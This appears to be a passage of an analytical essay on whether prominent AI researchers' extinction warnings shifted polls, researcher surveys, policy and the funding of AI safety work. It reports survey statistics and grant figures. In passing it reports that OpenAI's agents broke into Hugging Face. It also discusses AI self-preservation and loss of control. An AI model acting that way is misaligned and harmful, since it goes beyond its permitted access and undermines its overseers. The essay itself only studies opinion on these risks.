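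Two readers of a summary of these results disagreed about why a CNN clip featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking had done especially well. One suggested that Hawking's reputation was the reason, while the other credited the smooth delivery of James Barrat, a writer who appears in the same clip. The data can't settle this, because the items differed in length, wording and format as well as in who spoke.

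A proper test would give everyone the same text and vary only the name on it, as Huber and colleagues did with reviewers, and would need groups much larger than 50. If the change in people's estimates typically varies by about 15 points from person to person, groups of 50 can reliably detect a difference between two messengers only if it is at least about 8 points, which is larger than the average effect in the 2023 study. Detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 900 people per group.

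### What the polls can show

After the September warnings, most Americans were worried about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most people feared AI models would act on their own to harm humans, and wanted development to slow but not stop. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (8 October 2026) covered an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

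These figures don't show what people would have thought without the warnings from Hinton, Amodei and the others, because nearly everyone heard those warnings at about the same time as the news about Hugging Face, data centres and jobs. Much of the concern was also old. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70 percent already agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction.

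Politicians probably influenced the answers as well. About three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump had said on 13 September that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen". Some Republicans may have deferred to him rather than to any scientist, though the parties may have differed before he spoke.

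A pollster who happened to be interviewing people in the second week of September could do better by comparing those who answered just before Coxon's post with those who answered just after it. Even that comparison would measure the effect of the whole episode rather than of Coxon's warning alone, because Hubinger, who is more senior, endorsed the warning so quickly that almost nobody heard it for long without the endorsement.

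### Two effects on policy

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and announced there that Yoshua Bengio would chair a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated experts to advise on the first full report.

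Bengio, who had signed letters to governments, now organised the evidence that governments read. His Turing Award and his warnings may both have helped him get the post, though the British government might well have commissioned a similar report from somebody else. He did not use the post to issue another warning. The first full report made no policy recommendations, and it reported that experts' opinions on the likelihood of a loss of control within the next several years ranged from implausible to likely.

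Amodei's essay had a quicker effect. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, including office space, access badges and company laptops, so they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Altman promised something similar the same day, and ABC News listed both companies as committed four days later. But this is weak evidence of deference to scientists, because Amodei and Altman run the companies that made the promises, and OpenAI had endorsed independent assessments a few days before the essay appeared.

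### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, did not believe the companies wanted restraint. He had attacked Amodei in August in a dispute over how Anthropic talks about AI's risks (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the calls for restraint were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written in their favour.

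EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* describes what the labs might gain from a slowdown. Slowing down voluntarily could prevent stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports would hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. The labs could use the time to earn back their investments, and a pause would give them a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving. These motives are plausible except for the last, which fits badly with the timing, since OpenAI was announcing some of its largest advances in the same month that the labs called for a slowdown.

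The same suspicion of self-interest applies to Huang's reassurance, because he sells more chips if nobody slows down. Some of the people who gave warnings also made sacrifices. Hinton gave up his job. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, although he still owns shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing, saying that the company had too much safety work to do.

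How much a warning should persuade us depends partly on what the speaker gives up by making it. Suppose the head of a lab would be 60 percent likely to call for a slowdown if the danger were serious and 50 percent likely if it were slight, because the call is good for business in either case. The call should then raise the odds that the danger is serious by a factor of only 1.2. Suppose also that a given researcher would be 4 percent likely to resign and give up unvested shares if the danger were serious, and 1 percent likely if it were slight. That researcher's resignation should raise the odds by a factor of 4. But the labs employ thousands of people, and at 1 percent each, dozens would resign even if the danger were slight, so the number of resignations is better evidence than the fact that someone resigned.

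Sceptics have already had to give up some of their predictions. When Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that the proposal was not genuine and that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk endorsed the idea three months later, though doing so required no sacrifice from him. Anthropic made a greater sacrifice in November when it decided to delay its next model by at least six weeks, which partly meets Sacks' challenge.

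Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. In September OpenAI said it wanted mandatory national safety requirements. Its lobbying on the next audit bill will be better evidence of its intentions than another statement from Altman.

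## Whether other researchers came to share the leaders' views

If Hinton and Bengio changed their colleagues' minds in 2023, surveys of AI researchers from before and after that spring should show it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two such surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The first ran between June and August 2022 and had 738 participants. The second ran in October 2023, about five months after Hinton left Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, and had 2,778 participants.

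### The same median twice

Both surveys went to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Respondents had to assume that there will one day be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2022 and 2023, as it had been in an earlier survey in 2016.

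A median can hide a good deal of movement because people like round numbers. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 10 percent, and if another two or three in every hundred had done so, the median would have risen to about 10 percent. By 2023, opinion had moved slightly away from Hinton and Bengio, with that share down to 38 percent and the mean down from 14 to 9 percent.

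With 559 answers to this question in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the ten-point fall is more than four times its standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain it. A change in who answered is more plausible. The 2023 survey added three conferences and a journal to the two conferences covered in 2022, but authors from the original two gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else, so the wider coverage probably isn't the reason. Almost a quarter of the 2022 respondents also skipped this question, compared with 3 percent in 2023. If they were less worried than the rest, the 2022 figure is too high. They would have had to be much less worried to explain the whole fall, though, with only about 7 percent of them giving the bad outcome a chance of 10 percent or more.

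The figures are evidence against the idea that the warnings quickly converted a large part of the field, but they don't show that researchers ignored their famous colleagues. The surveys compare two groups of researchers and don't track the same people over time. If a tenth of the field had raised their estimates to follow Hinton and another tenth had lowered theirs to follow LeCun, the median could have stayed the same even though a fifth of the field had deferred to one of them. Estimates might also have fallen further without the warnings, or risen after the surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round in 2024, which could show whether the warnings had a slower effect.

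The 2023 statement was about how much priority extinction risk deserves, so opinions about priorities are a fairer test. The share of respondents who thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022. It was 70 percent in 2023, a change from 2022 well within the margin of error. Most of the field's shift towards safety research therefore came before Hinton and Bengio raised the alarm. Other eminent people may have contributed to it, including Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, who was already making the case for concern in 2014.

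Forecasts of timing did move sharply, with the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance going from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the next one. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Hinton and Bengio had shortened their own forecasts in the same period as the sharp shift. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between the two surveys, and researchers brought forward their forecasts for 21 of 32 narrower milestones, few of which feature in anybody's public warnings. The shift therefore looks more like a reaction to what the new systems could do than deference to Hinton and Bengio. Researchers seem to have reached the two men's conclusion that powerful AI may come soon, without becoming more worried about what it would do.

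Two smaller results support the same conclusion. Researchers gave similar estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome regardless of seniority, so the two laureates were not speaking for a generally worried older generation. And in 2023, 55 percent of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59 percent the year before. This view is hard to reconcile with the fact that Hinton and Bengio share those concerns, although respondents may have been thinking of the general public.

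### Why a 5 percent chance need not be the main worry

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people who had recently posted AI papers on a preprint site. They ran the survey in June and July 2024, kept 4,260 responses, and did not ask for probabilities. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, and only 3.4 percent named existential risk. Respondents more often named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and job losses (7.1).

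O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers think of AI as a fairly normal technology, and that a few powerful voices dominate a public debate that doesn't represent them. Their 3 percent is the share of researchers who named extinction as a top worry, while the 5 percent median from AI Impacts is an estimate of how likely extinction is. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and the chance that AI-made falsehoods will corrupt elections at 60 percent, they might all worry most about the likelier harm. The median estimate for extinction would then be 5 percent, but nobody would name it as a top worry. Another 100 might all put extinction at 1 percent and all name it, because nothing else would be as bad.

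The AI Impacts respondents ranked the dangers much as the London respondents did, and the two groups agree with each other more than the two research teams do. Among the AI Impacts respondents, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven scenarios they rated.

Someone who really believed in a 5 percent chance of extinction might still be expected to worry about it more than about fake news, since 5 percent of eight billion people is 400 million. Researchers may worry more about harms that are close at hand and that they can do something about, or they may often use "5 percent" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Only about a tenth of the AI Impacts respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so many of the estimates probably took a few seconds.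 An admired colleague would be expected to shift such loosely held opinions easily, so it is more surprising that the estimates did not rise in 2023.

The London figure of 3.4 percent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0) separately. One answer filed under safety was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." Together with the 3.4 percent, these categories account for at most 12 percent of answers, slightly more than malicious use. But a sceptic could also merge malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which together account for nearly 25 percent. Existential risk was the chief worry of a minority however the answers are sorted.

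### Objections to both surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues think the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its value. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Part of the funding came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety.

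Wording affects such answers. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and asked others how likely it was to exist by given years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which ordinary graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

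However, AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent human disempowerment in three different wordings, and each median was 5 or 10 percent. People who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, attributes doubts about its methods to misunderstandings in its FAQ. The wording also matters less for comparing 2022 with 2023 than for deciding whether 5 percent is the right number, because a question that inflates estimates should do so in both years.

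The London question is slanted too, because it allows only one worry and favours whatever comes to mind first, which may be whatever was in the news that month. The sample was also broader. About a quarter of respondents said their jobs did not mostly involve AI, so some were not really colleagues of Hinton or LeCun.

Both groups' surveys had low response rates. AI Impacts, which paid participants and revealed little about the subject in advance, heard from 17 percent of those it contacted in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023. The London team did not pay participants and reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which includes everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3 percent of those invited finished it, and the analysis uses responses from 4.3 percent.

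Large samples do not fix this problem. Suppose 5 percent of researchers worry most about existential risk. They will make up 2.6 percent of the sample if they are half as likely as others to respond, and 9.5 percent if they are twice as likely. The comparison between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable, provided the same sorts of people declined to answer each time.

### Looking for deference directly

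Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) came closer to measuring deference. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the three surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8 percent, and grouped them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9 percent, saw both as high, compared with 21.2 percent of the public. Another 20.6 percent were simply positive, compared with 4.4 percent of the public, and 9.5 percent were sceptical, compared with 25.3 percent of the public.

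Bao and her co-authors also tested whether these attitudes were linked to deference to scientific authority. That is a general trait, so measuring it may not reveal much about the influence of particular leaders. If people who readily defer to scientists split evenly between Hinton and LeCun, deference could be common yet show no overall link with worry. It would be more useful to ask people whom they defer to, as Clarke asked forum users about timelines.

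In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for other explanations of the disagreement. He surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics, and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own, people could always switch them off, and others overstated the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

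Many respondents barely knew the ideas they were judging. 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and acquire resources. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. However, the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject.

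Field's survey included a small experiment in which he randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts and asked for their opinions before and after. One text was by Stuart Russell, whom Field chose partly because he is highly regarded. The others were a well-known essay by the technologist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article on AI misuse that did not mention extinction. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the four changed opinions by a clearly measurable amount.

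This is weak evidence that authority has little effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. If changes of opinion typically vary by 0.7 points on the five-point scale, a comparison of groups that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 points or more. The texts also differed in content, so even a large effect would not have shown whether readers trusted Russell or liked his argument.

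### The divide between labs and universities

Deference to an employer could shape researchers' views as much as deference to a laureate. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive.

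All the lab researchers said they discussed these scenarios regularly at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it. One was impressed that the leaders "bring them up on their own". University researchers seemed to be under pressure not to discuss them. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought academics feared losing funding. Some university researchers may therefore be more worried than they admit to colleagues, like the people in Granovetter's chains before somebody spoke first. This reluctance should affect anonymous surveys less than open discussion.

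The leaders' encouragement is only one possible cause of the divide. One former lab employee said that people inside the companies remembered earlier arguments against rapid progress, which "just turned out to be false". If so, lab employees are responding to evidence that academics have not seen firsthand. Interviewees also said that believers tend to leave universities for the labs, and that companies need to impress investors.

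People who leave a lab can help distinguish these explanations, because they remember what they saw there but no longer answer to its leaders. If evidence explains the divide, they should still think like their former colleagues. The four former lab employees in the study had mixed views about how clear the path was. This hints that the workplace influences people's views, but four people are far too few to show this, and doubters may be more likely to leave. The sample was also unusual because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations.

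### How far the safety leaders are from the field

The gap is wider between AI researchers in general and the leaders of the safety community. In a February 2026 survey, 59 people attending a private summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent, five times the AI Impacts figure for an extremely bad outcome. Their lowest was 5 percent, about the same as the typical researcher's estimate in that 2023 survey.

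Some of the difference comes from the question, because permanent disempowerment covers more than extinction. One attendee put the chance of extinction itself below 10 percent. The survey also came more than two years later, after much progress in AI. Most important, the organisers had invited people who work on existential risk. That selection alone could produce a large gap, so the gap can't show how much the leaders have influenced the field.

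The summit survey also confirms that considering a risk highly probable is different from giving it high priority. Attendees leaned very slightly towards devoting less of the community's extra effort to takeover by misaligned AI. Almost three quarters wanted more of that effort to go to the danger that people would use AI to seize power, which many thought the community had neglected.

| Survey | Date | Answers | Question or statement | Result |
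|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | June–August 2022 | 559 | Probability that the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,704 | The same | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 3,718 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
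| Severin Field | Published 2025 | 111 at most | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 | Interviews on whether automated AI research is a serious risk | 20 ranked it among the most severe and urgent |
| Safety leaders at a summit | February 2026 | 59 | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | Median 25% |

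A reader could pick a row from this table to support almost any claim about what AI researchers think. Respondents could agree with Field's statement, as 77 percent did, without thinking a catastrophe was likely, and 43 percent of his respondents also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Only the first two rows show how similar people answered the same question at different times, and both are more than three years old.

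### Whether researchers now want to slow down

A newer survey suggests that opinion may have changed since. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. He presented this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners".

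Many AI researchers also favored slower progress in 2023. AI Impacts asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose somewhat or much slower progress, 27 percent the current speed, and 39 percent somewhat or much faster. The London survey the next year asked whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten respondents disagreed and 29 percent agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025).

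The rise from 35 percent to more than half may not show a shift in opinion, though chance is very unlikely to explain it, even with only 400 respondents in the new survey. The two surveys may not have drawn on the same kind of researchers, and they asked different questions. AI Impacts asked about global progress in general and did not offer stopping as an answer, whereas the new finding concerns frontier development and counts people who want to stop it. Someone who likes rapid progress in medical AI might still want the frontier labs to slow down.

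Who is surveyed matters just as much. A survey of safety researchers could easily find a majority for slowing down even if no one had changed their mind. In Field's survey, most safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. The November figure could therefore reflect either a shift in opinion or a different group of respondents. Repeating the 2023 question with authors from the same conferences would show which.

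### Separating authority from evidence

Even a clear shift in 2026 would not show that researchers had followed their leaders, because both may have responded to the same evidence. Famous and obscure researchers alike saw GPT-4 in 2023 and heard about the Hugging Face break-in in 2026. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) expects evidence to bring about any future agreement, with beliefs converging "as risks become more apparent" and discussion among experts speeding this up. Warnings and evidence also often arrive together. Axios, for example, reported Pachocki's doubts about continuing at maximum speed alongside the break-in that had made such fears concrete.

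People may not be able to say whether their own observations or the leaders' views persuaded them. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, said she had worked in AI for ten years and the speed of progress kept surprising her. She also mentioned that many prominent leaders, including Hassabis, supported having the ability to slow down. Her own experience may have been enough to persuade her, or the leaders' support may have made it easier to sign.

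A simple model shows why surveys alone can't separate the two influences. Let Δ be the change in a researcher's estimate of the risk, and suppose that

Δ = aE + bA + ε

Here E is 1 if the researcher has seen a new piece of evidence and 0 if not, and A is 1 if the researcher has heard a leader's opinion of it and 0 if not. The effect of the evidence is a, the effect of the leader's opinion is b, and ε covers everything else. If everyone who sees the evidence also hears the leader, E and A are always equal. Only the sum a + b can then be estimated, however many people take part.

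An experiment can separate the effect of a leader's opinion from the effect of the evidence by assigning researchers at random to four groups. The first group receives nothing, the second a technical account of an incident, the third a leader's estimate without reasons, and the fourth both. Suppose risk estimates rise by 1 point in the first group, 4 in the second, 3 in the third and 5 in the fourth. Compared with the first group, the evidence alone adds 3 points and the opinion alone adds 2. But the opinion adds only 1 point for those who also read the evidence, which suggests that researchers who see only the opinion partly use it as a substitute for the evidence.

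The fourth group could also rise by more than the separate effects combined, perhaps by 9 points. In that case, the leader's opinion would be making people take the evidence more seriously, which is one way Hinton and Bengio could have sped up a change of view.

Anyone's opinion is some evidence, so the experiment also needs groups that hear the same estimate from an ordinary researcher. Comparing them with the groups that hear it from an eminent one would measure how much eminence adds to the estimate's influence. The question should be one that the leaders have not yet publicly addressed. For example, the organisers could privately ask eminent and ordinary researchers how much a newly reported incident raises the chance of losing control of AI within ten years, then pick one of each who gave the same answer, so that nobody has to be deceived about whose estimate they are hearing.

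Adding the ordinary researcher's estimate, alone and alongside the evidence, would bring the number of groups to six. A survey as large as the one in 2023 could put about 450 people in each. If changes in people's estimates vary by about 15 points, the survey could reliably detect a difference of about 3 points between groups. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the change lasted.

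Researchers can also compare opinions just before and just after an event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey of experts, successful forecasters and the public that opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published new results on the length of tasks AI models can complete. Comparing answers from either side of that date, as a pollster could have done with Coxon's post, would help to show how experts respond to new evidence that comes without a laureate's warning. A lecture scheduled months ahead, such as Christiano's in Toronto, offers the opposite case, an opinion whose date does not depend on the latest incident. But such a comparison works only if little else happens that week, which was unlikely in the autumn of 2026.

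Researchers could also compare the former students of two laureates who disagree, Bengio and LeCun. Both groups of students saw the same public evidence in 2023, but their teachers drew opposite conclusions from it. If the two groups' estimates had moved in parallel until that spring and then separated, the new systems alone could not easily explain the split. But students choose their teachers, so the two groups may have interpreted the evidence differently from the start. Teachers also pass on reasons, and a student persuaded by Bengio's arguments is not deferring to him. The researchers would need to ask the students for their reasons, then check whether the students still found those reasons convincing when someone else presented them.

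## How prominence steers money and research topics

Grants can change what a field studies without changing anyone's mind about AI risk. A researcher who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe may still work on alignment if grants are available for it, and a worried one may work on something else if they aren't. If funders favour people who are already prominent, those people's questions will get more attention than their colleagues', whoever is right about the danger.

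### What a first grant is worth

Scientists who win one grant tend to win more, but this could be because they are better scientists. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) separates the effect of winning from the effect of talent. It uses records from the main Dutch programme for young scientists, which gives €250,000 grants to applicants who have recently finished a doctorate. Committees score the applicants and fund only those above a cut-off. The last two winners and the first two losers have nearly identical scores, so which of them wins is close to chance. If the narrow winners do better later, the grant is the likely reason.

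| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, researchers who had narrowly won the first grant had received more than twice as much money from later grants as those who had narrowly missed it, a difference of about €180,000 per person. Yet they did not have more publications or citations. Reviewers may have taken the first grant as a sign of quality, or the money may have given the winners time to write better proposals.

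Narrow losers were also less likely to apply for the mid-career grant. Like the biologists who avoided a star's subfield, some stayed away without anyone turning them away. Among those who applied, about 25 percent of narrow losers won the grant, compared with 44 percent of narrow winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of all narrow losers would have won instead of 10 percent. By this estimate, discouragement explains a little under a third of the gap, or less if the people who didn't apply had weaker proposals.

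Studies in other countries also find that grant winners get more money at first, but they differ on how long this lasts. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that British medical researchers who won an early grant went on to raise more research income, as the Dutch winners did. *Early-career setback and future career impact* reports that US researchers who narrowly missed an NIH grant received $0.29 million less from the NIH over the next five years than those who narrowly won one, but that the gap disappeared in the following five years. It also reports that the narrow losers outperformed the narrow winners. The Matthew effect therefore exists in some funding systems, but early losers can recover, perhaps more easily where there are many places to apply.

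### Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety researchers have fewer places to apply for funding than biomedical researchers. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, mostly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

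Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and training new people. The organisation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

A digest for grant-seekers, *AI safety funder bulletin*, compares the main philanthropic funders, partly by guesswork:

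| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 8 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2 |
| Six smaller funders | $29M | at least $50M | 8 |
| Total | $554M | $1,780M | 109 |

Coefficient's share is 72 percent of the 2025 money and 56 percent of the money expected in 2026. The formula that earlier turned unequal influence into an effective number of opinions can do the same for funders. If sᵢ is each funder's share of the total, the effective number of equal-sized funders is

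N = 1 / Σsᵢ²

This gives 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. Funding in 2025 was about as concentrated as it would be with two equal funders, although the list names eleven.

The figures depend on what counts as AI safety. For 2024, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's funding at $63.6 million, well under half of the organisation's own total. The bulletin counts some money twice, because one funder gave it to another, and leaves out government spending and what the frontier labs spend on their own staff. Governments and the labs would have had to spend $246 million between them to bring Coefficient's share of the 2025 total below half. The labs may well have spent that much, but outside researchers with unusual ideas can't apply for money that labs spend on their own staff.

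Governments also depend on this philanthropy, though less obviously. According to 80,000 Hours, many of the people they hired when setting up AI safety institutes had gained their experience in grant-funded fellowships and research programmes. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says the institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

Few people decide where the money goes. The funders in the table have 109 staff between them, and a typical Coefficient grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The donors can also overrule the staff. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped paying for some causes that Coefficient's staff had been supporting. 80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers that applicants are so anxious to please that they may treat a passing remark as a condition of funding.

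New donors should make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but most of the new money will come from AI companies. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Anthropic has since listed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, already have much of their wealth invested in AI.

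Redwood Research, one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. The effective number of funders could therefore rise while the field becomes more dependent on one industry.

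### What a famous name can raise

Coefficient recently approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who left mathematical research for AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with him. Few newcomers to a field could raise so much so quickly. But the money is for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and a Fields Medal is a relevant qualification for recruiting them, though it would be a weaker one for judging which alignment methods will work.

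Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. It has also made large new commitments to groups it already supported, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. These grants look like the Matthew effect, though the funder has watched such people work for years and may know how good they are. The Dutch study could rule out differences in ability only because it compared people with nearly the same scores.

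Investors have put much larger sums behind eminent researchers who disagree about the danger:

- **Yoshua Bengio** launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It aims to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- **Ilya Sutskever** co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company raised $1 billion that September and reportedly $2 billion more the following spring, and says its only product will be a safe superintelligence.
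- **Yann LeCun** left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which announced in March 2026 that it had raised about $1 billion. It is building systems that learn how the physical world works, which LeCun considers a better route to intelligence than language models.

Sutskever signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and LeCun isn't worried about extinction at all, yet each raised at least $1 billion. Investors were probably paying for their skill at building AI and the colleagues they could attract, not their opinions on risk. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has a smaller budget, but it has no shares to sell, so the difference doesn't show that people with money reject his opinions.

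The money still gives each founder power over what other people study. AMI Labs' first funding round was nearly twice what all the philanthropies in the table gave to AI safety in 2025. LeCun can use the funding to hire researchers to test his ideas about how machines should learn, even if they worry more than he does about where that leads.

### How fast safety papers multiplied

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences based on their titles and abstracts. They counted a paper as AI safety only if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.

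| Year | Papers accepted | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The overall growth of AI research explains very little of the rise in safety papers. Five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). But if safety had kept its 2020 share, the ten conferences would have accepted about 99 safety papers in 2025 instead of 1,282. The classification is imperfect, and when two models disagreed about a label, one author agreed with the study's label 73 percent of the time, but errors on that scale could not produce a thirteenfold rise in share.

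The share tripled between 2020 and 2023, then rose 2.7-fold in one year. Most of the 2024 papers date from after the spring of 2023, so the timing fits the idea that Hinton, Bengio and the one-sentence statement drew people in. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the months just before would explain the timing equally well. Interest in safety was also growing long before then. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that publications had increased since 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason.

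The papers' topics help to separate the two explanations. Three topics account for 72 percent of the papers: interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422), and training models to behave as intended (398). Over the period, research moved from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models. Only 28 papers (1.3 percent) were mainly about the topics closest to Hinton's and Bengio's warnings: biological risks, dangerous capabilities, scheming, and "control", which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. If those warnings had caused most of the growth, that share should be larger.

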